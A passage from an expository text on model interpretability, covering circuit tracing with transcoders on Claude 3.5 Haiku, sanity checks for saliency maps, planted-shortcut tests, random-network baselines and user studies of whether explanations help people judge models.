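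This is far below the 86% to 96% agreement that TREPAN's trees reached, but those trees predicted one of a few classes, while a language model predicts one of thousands of tokens. Errors also build up, because a small error in the transcoder's approximation of an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer.

### What the error terms absorb

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain the original model's answer to a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a second, local replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the full replacement uses the transcoder's reconstructions as they are, while the local one adds back whatever the reconstructions missed. It also freezes the attention patterns at their values in the original model.

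The local replacement's outputs match the original's exactly, but this match doesn't measure how good the explanation is, because adding an error term can make any surrogate match. For example, the best linear surrogate for the fraud network predicts log-odds of 0 for every applicant. For the applicant whose log-odds are 1.4, we can get perfect agreement by adding an error term of 1.4, which then accounts for the entire prediction.

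A better measure is how much of the explanation has to pass through the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the tokens in the prompt activate features, which then affect other features and the output. On one example prompt, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone, compared with 37% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer.

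With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features, tokens and error terms. In this respect the graph resembles a stack of logistic regressions, though the contributions are valid only for one prompt. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why.

Researchers can test a graph by altering a feature in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size was right, but the last digit matched 9 plus 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit this pattern, since 6 plus 6 would end in 2. The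 researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

Broader tests gave mixed results. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the original and the local replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about the original model, but researchers still have to check each one. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself, have replicated and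 extended the work.

### A perfect copy that skips a step

The local replacement can follow a different route from the original model even when the transcoder has no error at all. Take a network with four inputs, each either 1 or −1, that has to say whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It does this in two steps:

$$e = \max(0, a - b - 1), \quad f = \max(0, b - a - 1), \quad g = \max(0, c - d - 1), \quad h = \max(0, d - c - 1),$$

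$$\text{answer} = \max(0,\; e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. The first layer therefore produces one 1 for each pair that differs, and the second layer checks that there are two 1s.

In a recent experiment, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, four first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph shows the inputs leading directly to the answer, as if the network had memorised a list, but deleting the connection between the two layers stops the real network from producing the right answer.

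The training objective encourages this shortcut. Activating another feature in the second layer increases the sparsity penalty much more than letting an already active feature write to a later layer. A shallow copy can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a copy with the right steps.

Something similar may happen in real language models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, by contrast, had roughly equal numbers throughout. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true steps GPT-2 takes.

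Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler surrogate can misrepresent the original model. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, and some of the steps they remove are only repetition. But in the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

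### Millions of features and seven coefficients

The logistic regressions in the 90-dataset benchmark had at most seven coefficients, while Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features. Spending one minute on each feature would take 57 years without a break.

Nobody has to read all of them to explain a single answer, since only a few hundred are active at each token. But even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues cut it down to the parts with the most influence on the output. For one prompt that asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym, the trade-off between size and completeness looked like this:

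| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from the remaining parts of the graph rather than from error terms and deleted nodes. The smallest version is still almost four times the benchmark's limit of seven, and it explains one token in one prompt. Many graphs have hundreds of nodes even after pruning. To make them readable, the researchers group related features by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

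A logistic regression's coefficients apply to every case, and the nearest equivalent here is the fixed weight between two features. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features with no obvious relation. Some pairs with a large weight are never active together, so that weight never affects an output. The researchers can filter out such weights by accounting for how often two features are active together, but the result then depends heavily on those statistics as well as on the weights.

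The fixed weights were much easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features active during two-digit addition. This narrow task has 10,000 possible problems, and 2,931 features of the 18-layer model's transcoder play a prominent part in it. A linear model can do the same sums with two coefficients, both equal to 1, but it takes the numbers as inputs, while the language model has to extract them from text.

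## Tests of explanation methods where the right answer is known

A saliency map may suggest that a network recognised a bird by its beak, but the map is hard to check because there is usually no independent record of what the network used. The theorems on feature attribution give reason to expect mistakes, but they don't show how often the methods go wrong on networks that people actually train.

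Researchers can test explanation methods on cases where they know part of the right answer beforehand. They can erase what a network has learned and see whether the explanation changes, or train the network to use a shortcut and see whether the explanation reveals it. They can also check whether different methods agree, which is a weaker test but doesn't require knowing the answer.

### Scrambling the network

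Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if it has nothing to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, working back from the output layer to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. That network got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that hardly changes in either test can't depend much on what the network learned.

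The gradient passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back through the network. It failed, because its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

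With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the scores had become random, and the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, at least with a black baseline. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are not black, and scrambling the weights gives those pixels unrelated scores with random signs. The rank correlation between the old and new maps is then 0 if we keep the signs, but about 0.98 if we ignore them, because the maps agree on which pixels are zero. The unsigned map would still look like a digit, and someone could easily mistake it for an explanation.

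The results also depend on the design of the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the scrambling test with one that blurs the regions a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score drops. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the blurring test, the reverse of the scrambling result. They attribute the disagreement to two problems with the scrambling test.

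The first is that it rewards noise. One common measure of how alike two maps are is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares them patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two identical patches give 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so they give a value near 0, which counts as an excellent pass. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do better than any real explanation method. Gradients in ReLU networks are quite noisy, and Binder and colleagues think this helps explain why they score so well.

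The second problem is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. In residual networks, a widely used type, extra connections also carry information past each layer. Scrambling a single layer of a residual network left its scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had only partly changed, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

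Test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed by highlighting the object that determined the answer. In a picture with only one object, an outline looks much like a good explanation, so the original test may have been unlikely to distinguish them.

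I think the test is still useful for rejecting a method, provided that the whole network is random. A map that looks the same when every weight is random can't help anyone find a fault in the weights. Passing the test is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled an image classifier called HiT, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would have changed a lot too.

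### Planting a shortcut

Scrambling can show that an explanation ignores the network, but researchers can only tell what the explanation should have shown if they know what the network relies on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto pictures of sky and all the dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still chose the animal that had been paired with them 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

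They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. A second comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own scores for the background alone, and every method reached at least 0.78. This comparison is lenient because it partly compares a method with itself. Still, most of the methods put a good deal of importance on the background.

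Saliency maps did worse on other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image was very similar to the map from a network trained with the right label (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99), so it wouldn't help anyone find the mistake. The gradient map from a network trained on pictures of clothes also looked similar to the one from a network trained on handwritten digits (SSIM of 0.70), although their rankings of which pixels matter most were almost unrelated (rank correlation of 0.001).

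The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, but someone checking a network before a hospital uses it usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The network had to estimate bone age from the hand X-rays, and the researchers planted a hospital tag in the images of children before puberty. In other versions the planted signal was a striped pattern or a slight blur in the background.

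To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they took images that it had put in other classes, added the tag, and counted how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a network as relying on a signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. Then they gave tagged images to both kinds of network and measured how closely each saliency map resembled a map that highlights only the tag:

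| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag, even though the columns for networks that do use it look encouraging on their own. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

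The researchers also looked at ordinary images without the tag, which may be all that a checker has. On hand X-rays, the maps from the two kinds of network had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation, which had 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the tag. The numbers support this less clearly, because 0.35 is a weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But any two separately trained networks may give somewhat different maps, and a checker normally has only one network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) addresses the same problem and is more positive about some methods.

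The 2022 experiments also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, such as "hospital tag". TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than saliency maps. But it missed the blur, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts didn't reveal that anything was wrong. The experiments also covered explanations that rank the training images by their influence on a prediction. Images with the planted signal rose in the ranking, but this helps only if the person checking the model picks a test image that contains the signal and knows what to look for.

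Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
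| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more doubtful, but without a warning they didn't reject the classifier. With one, only the TCAV group did. An earlier study of 54 people in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* suggests why. Participants firmly rejected networks with scrambled weights or bad training labels, but mostly because they could see wrong predictions. That helps less with a shortcut, because the predictions stay right as long as new images contain the same shortcut. Most participants noticed that the maps for the shortcut network highlighted the wrong part of the image, and some recommended it anyway. (Clinicians in a later experiment also followed a biased model despite its explanations.)

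These results conflict less than they seem to with LIME's success in exposing the classifier that sorted posts about religion by their message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in the posts people were reading, and anyone can see that it has nothing to do with atheism. But a blur is hard to see and has no name, and a tag that is missing from the checker's sample can't show up on any map made from that sample.

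Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that developers can also deliberately build discriminatory models for which SHAP and LIME give harmless-looking explanations.

### When explanations disagree

Most people who use these tools have no planted answer to check an explanation against and no time to make one, but they often have two explanations that conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem, defined disagreement based on interviews with data scientists, and measured how often it happens. Of those interviewed, 84% said they ran into it in their daily work.

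The data scientists had little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. The paper's proposals for future work include better ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones, and possibly rebuilding explanation methods from scratch on shared principles.

Two explanation methods can give different results and both be correct. SHAP and the gradient did so for the small fraud network because they measure different things. A data scientist who doesn't know this may pick the explanation that looks most familiar or convenient.

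*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that explanation methods agree more about it. This could be useful if the methods agree because the network has become simpler. But agreement alone isn't evidence of faithfulness, because methods that share a flaw will also agree. In the scrambling tests, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave almost identical results, and both kept showing the bird.

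A method can also give different results each time it is run on the same model. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reproduces the activations it receives instead of imitating what a layer does to them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features were the same from one run to the next. They saw similar instability in three language models, though some autoencoder designs were more stable than others.

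If the autoencoder were uncovering a fixed list of the concepts the model uses, repeated runs should find mostly the same list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete inventory of what the model "truly" uses. By comparison, fitting an ordinary logistic regression twice gives the same coefficients, provided no input is redundant and a unique best fit exists.

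### Explanations of random language models

The scrambling test, originally designed for pictures, can also be applied to newer tools for interpreting language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some trained normally and some with random weights. They then applied the usual quality checks, including how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the activations and the auto-interpretability score, which measures how well an automatically written description of a feature matches the text that activates it.

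In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. A random model has learned nothing, so a high average score alone can't show that the features reflect something the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful but want researchers to report a random model's results alongside them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) argues that this is a problem for the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found "active" spots in its brain. A scan covers a huge number of spots, and if you test enough of them without correcting for the number of tests, some will appear active by chance.

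The paper starts with a similar demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe (a small model, often a logistic regression, that takes a network's activations as inputs) could predict the review's sentiment from them. The paper also cites related results for circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including in random networks.

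It sorts such failures into four kinds:

1. **Estimation error.** The explanation changes with the random seed, the data sample or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
2. **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The flat linear surrogate for the fraud network is an example.
3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
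4. **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe can recover a concept from the activations, for instance, and the researchers report that the network computes it.

More data and better statistics can deal with estimation error, but they can't remove non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest of the four problems. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit alone leaves the output always correct. One researcher could therefore report that the network works through $A$ and another that it works through $B$, both with perfect scores, and a preference for the smallest circuit wouldn't decide between them.

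An intervention settles the question in this case. If we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only $B$ predicts 0. Experiments that alter features, like the ones on Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, are therefore better evidence than a readable label. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

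For false discoveries of the dead-salmon kind, the paper proposes running every analysis again on randomised versions of the network. If a researcher makes $B$ of them and $k$ score at least as well as the real network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the real one.

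The paper tried this on three probing tasks with 100 random networks each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random networks. Random layers scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so a probe can still learn for itself that "awful" goes with bad reviews, and a researcher can wrongly credit the network with having learned it.

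For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Here the random versions kept the trained word representations, and only the layers above them were scrambled. The word representations alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers improve the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

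The paper calls passing this test "a low bar". A completely random network is only one possible comparison. Others include a network with a single block of layers scrambled, one trained on shuffled labels, and a half-trained copy, and each rules out a different mistake. All these experiments used small or fairly old models. They are good evidence that the methods can produce false explanations, but they don't show how often this happens in the models companies deploy today.

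### Planted and natural shortcuts

A planted shortcut like the hospital tag is easy to study because it sits in one place, goes with one class and has no medical meaning. Natural shortcuts are usually less clear-cut. The 2022 paper mentions a network meant to detect hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Differences between scanners may appear as slight changes of contrast across the whole image, which would make them more like the blur that every method struggled with than like the tag. The choice of scanner may also depend on how ill the patient is, so that even a doctor couldn't fully separate the shortcut from the real evidence.

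The ideal map may also be wrong, because it assumes that the network ignores the bones when the tag is present. Adding the tag switched the network's answer in more than 85% of cases, which shows that the tag has a large effect but doesn't prove that the network ignores the bones. A saliency map that gives some credit to the bones scores lower, though it might be right.

A failure in these tests is therefore more informative than a success. If a method can't distinguish a network that uses a hospital tag from one that doesn't, we have little reason to trust it to find a subtler signal. A method that finds the tag has passed only an easy test, and most of the tests so far use images. Adebayo and colleagues cite related work on text, in which a method's effectiveness depended on the task and the type of shortcut, and they leave open whether their own findings apply to other kinds of data.

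## Experiments with people who use models and explanations

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers test this by giving people a model, with or without an explanation, and recording what they do. These studies often conflate three outcomes. People may get better at predicting the model's output, trust the model more appropriately (following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong), or make better decisions.

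Any of these can happen without the others. A loan officer who has memorised a scoring formula can predict its every output and still approve a bad loan because it scored well. An officer who doesn't know the formula will make better decisions just by following its scores if they are right more often than she is.

### Predicting a logistic regression from its coefficients

Logistic regression is the standard that networks have to meet, so it matters how well people can predict one. In their user study, Dervovic and colleagues compared small logistic regressions with linearised versions of the same models. The linearised version replaces the sigmoid with three straight lines. If $z$ is the log-odds, it computes

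$$\tilde p = \max\left(0,\; \min\left(1,\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{2\alpha}\right)\right), \qquad \alpha \approx 2.6.$$

The output is 0 when the log-odds are below −2.6 and 1 when they are above 2.6, and it rises in a straight line in between. Dervovic and colleagues prove that this $\alpha$ gives the closest fit to the sigmoid, by squared error, of any function made of three straight pieces. Nobody has to retrain the model. Dividing a coefficient by 5.2 gives its effect on the probability, so the coefficient of 1.61 in the example of Alice and Bob becomes 0.31. Here is what one more unit of that input does at three starting points:

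| Log-odds before | Logistic regression | Linearised version |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.10 → 0.36 | 0.08 → 0.39 |
| −1.1 | 0.25 → 0.63 | 0.29 → 0.60 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 1.00 |

The linearised version adds 0.31 every time, unless it hits the limit, as in the last row. But linearising creates false certainty, because it turns any risk below about 7% into 0 and any risk above about 93% into 1. On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising hardly affected how well the models ranked borrowers by risk. But on data from Lending Club, a consumer lender, two of the more complex linearised models gave about 80% of borrowers a risk of exactly 0 or 1, which would be of little use to a lender who sets interest rates by risk.

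Participants in the user study saw the coefficients of two models with two inputs each. They were not told that one was a logistic regression and the other its linearised version. After three training examples, they worked through six scenarios in which one input changed. For each model, they said whether the output would go up or down, and whether it would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could answer "don't know" about the size of the change.

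On direction, the success rate was only slightly higher for the linearised models (a difference of 0.03 to 0.16, with 95% confidence). That makes sense, since a reader can get the direction from the sign of a coefficient in either model. On size, the difference was between 0.23 and 0.50. With logistic regression, "don't know" was the most common answer and the right answer was the least common. The participants hardly noticed the gap. The most common answer was that neither model was easier to use, while 13 participants preferred the linearised version and only one found logistic regression easier.

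The sample was small and unusual. Dervovic and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, the bank JP Morgan, and analysed the 36 of 46 respondents who had completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the scenarios. These people probably knew more about models than most borrowers do, so borrowers might do worse. But the participants had to guess each model's formula from a few examples. Someone who knew that a model was a logistic regression, and had a calculator, could have worked out every answer exactly. The study therefore shows that people can't judge the size of a change by looking at the coefficients, which is a weaker result than if they had known the formula.

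It also doesn't bring networks any closer to the interpretability of logistic regression. Straightening the sigmoid makes a logistic regression easier to use because the sigmoid's input is already a weighted sum. In a network, the log-odds are a nonlinear function of the inputs, and straightening the final step wouldn't change that.

### Seeing the coefficients of a linear model

A linear regression that predicts a price has no sigmoid, so its coefficients can be read directly in dollars. If seeing inside a model helps people use it, the benefit should appear with a model this easy to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, looked for that benefit in four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the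 data.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear regression. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

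The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including one group that had no model. Everyone else guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients.

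Being able to predict the model's estimates didn't help people use them better. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-input black box, although they said they were slightly more confident in it. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's estimates.

The more surprising result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds \$350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its prediction by \$700,000. People who could see that coefficient made estimates closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

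In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model. This let the researchers calculate the *weight of advice*, a standard measure of how far people move towards advice they receive:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1.2 million and settles on \$1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. It didn't differ significantly between the two-input model with visible coefficients and the eight-input black box. This time, however, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the price of the odd apartment.

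Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible coefficients had distracted people from the apartment, and that making their own estimate first had drawn their attention back to it. To test this, they recruited another 800 people and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but the difference was no longer significant among those who were warned.

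A rival explanation is that people who could guess the inflated prediction then anchored on their own guess. Anchoring can't fully explain the effect, because the effect also appeared in the last experiment, which didn't ask anyone to guess the prediction.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and professionals might behave differently. The coefficients did help the researchers, who found the three-bathroom apartment by reading them and working out where the model would go wrong. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone who has time to study it than to someone who uses it on one case after another.

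### Explanations that helped people with black boxes

The husky-and-wolf experiment in the paper that introduced LIME is the best-known evidence that explanations of black boxes help people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

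They showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
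|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. All the students saw a bad classifier, so we don't know whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too. The experiment therefore can't show that the explanations made trust more appropriate. The classifier was a logistic regression, but its inputs were features from a neural network, and people needed a post-hoc explanation to see what it was doing.

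Two other experiments in the same paper tested decisions that had a right answer. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues took the classifier that sorted posts about religion by their message headers and made a second version without many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Mechanical Turk workers who saw explanations of six documents from each classifier were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

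In the other experiment, workers with no machine-learning training improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. The results are impressive, but neither experiment included people who worked from the documents alone.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, added the missing comparison, but they measured whether people could predict the model's output rather than whether they made good decisions. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than \$50,000.

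In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and tried the new cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. Half the network's predictions in this test were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. In a second test, they saw a case with the network's prediction and had to say what the network would do after a few words or values changed. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

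On the income data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval 2 to 20 points). On film reviews, the gain was 1 point, which was not statistically significant. A *prototype* network, which classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one, raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the test with altered cases but not on the other test. None of the remaining methods had a clear effect, including one that combined four kinds of explanation.

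Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. Two successes are encouraging but not strong evidence. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed real benefits.

In one of the failures, the network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and changing three words made the rating negative. LIME had given each of those words a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would expect no change. Only 7 of 13 responses were right. LIME estimates the effect of removing words, but here the researchers had replaced them.

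The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings didn't predict whether they would get the answer right, so asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots

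Students may lack the experience to use these tools well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied professionals, first by watching 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used plots of an additive model's curves, and the other five used SHAP plots of a black box made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

The researchers had planted problems in the data, which came from the American census. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Both models therefore predicted a sharp jump in income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

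Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools on a larger scale. Those who used the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly, were more confident in their understanding and found the work less demanding. This is good evidence that a model designed to be readable has an advantage over a post-hoc explanation, though the two tools also draw their plots differently.

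About half the participants saw plots with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Compared with people who saw the real plots, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using the additive model, but about as willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready for deployment. That judgment had some basis, because the models were right about 90% of the time and the participants could not explore the data themselves. But many of them justified it simply by saying that there were plots, or made up a story to fit what the plots showed.

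More recent work has separated trust from appropriate reliance by recording people's answers before and after they see the model's advice. Researchers can then count how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite bad advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to correct advice, but also more likely to give up a correct answer for bad advice. The explanation interfaces improved understanding and trust, which the researchers think partly explains why people also relied on the system too much. But people who understood the inputs better, as measured by a test rather than their own rating, made better decisions with the system's help.

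### Image explanations and doctors' diagnoses

Suppose a doctor is right for 70% of patients and a model is right for 80%. Any explanation that persuades the doctor to follow the model more often will raise her accuracy towards 80%, even if it contains no information about the model. If the model is right for only 50% of patients, the same explanation will lower her accuracy. A trial has to include bad advice to show whether explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad.

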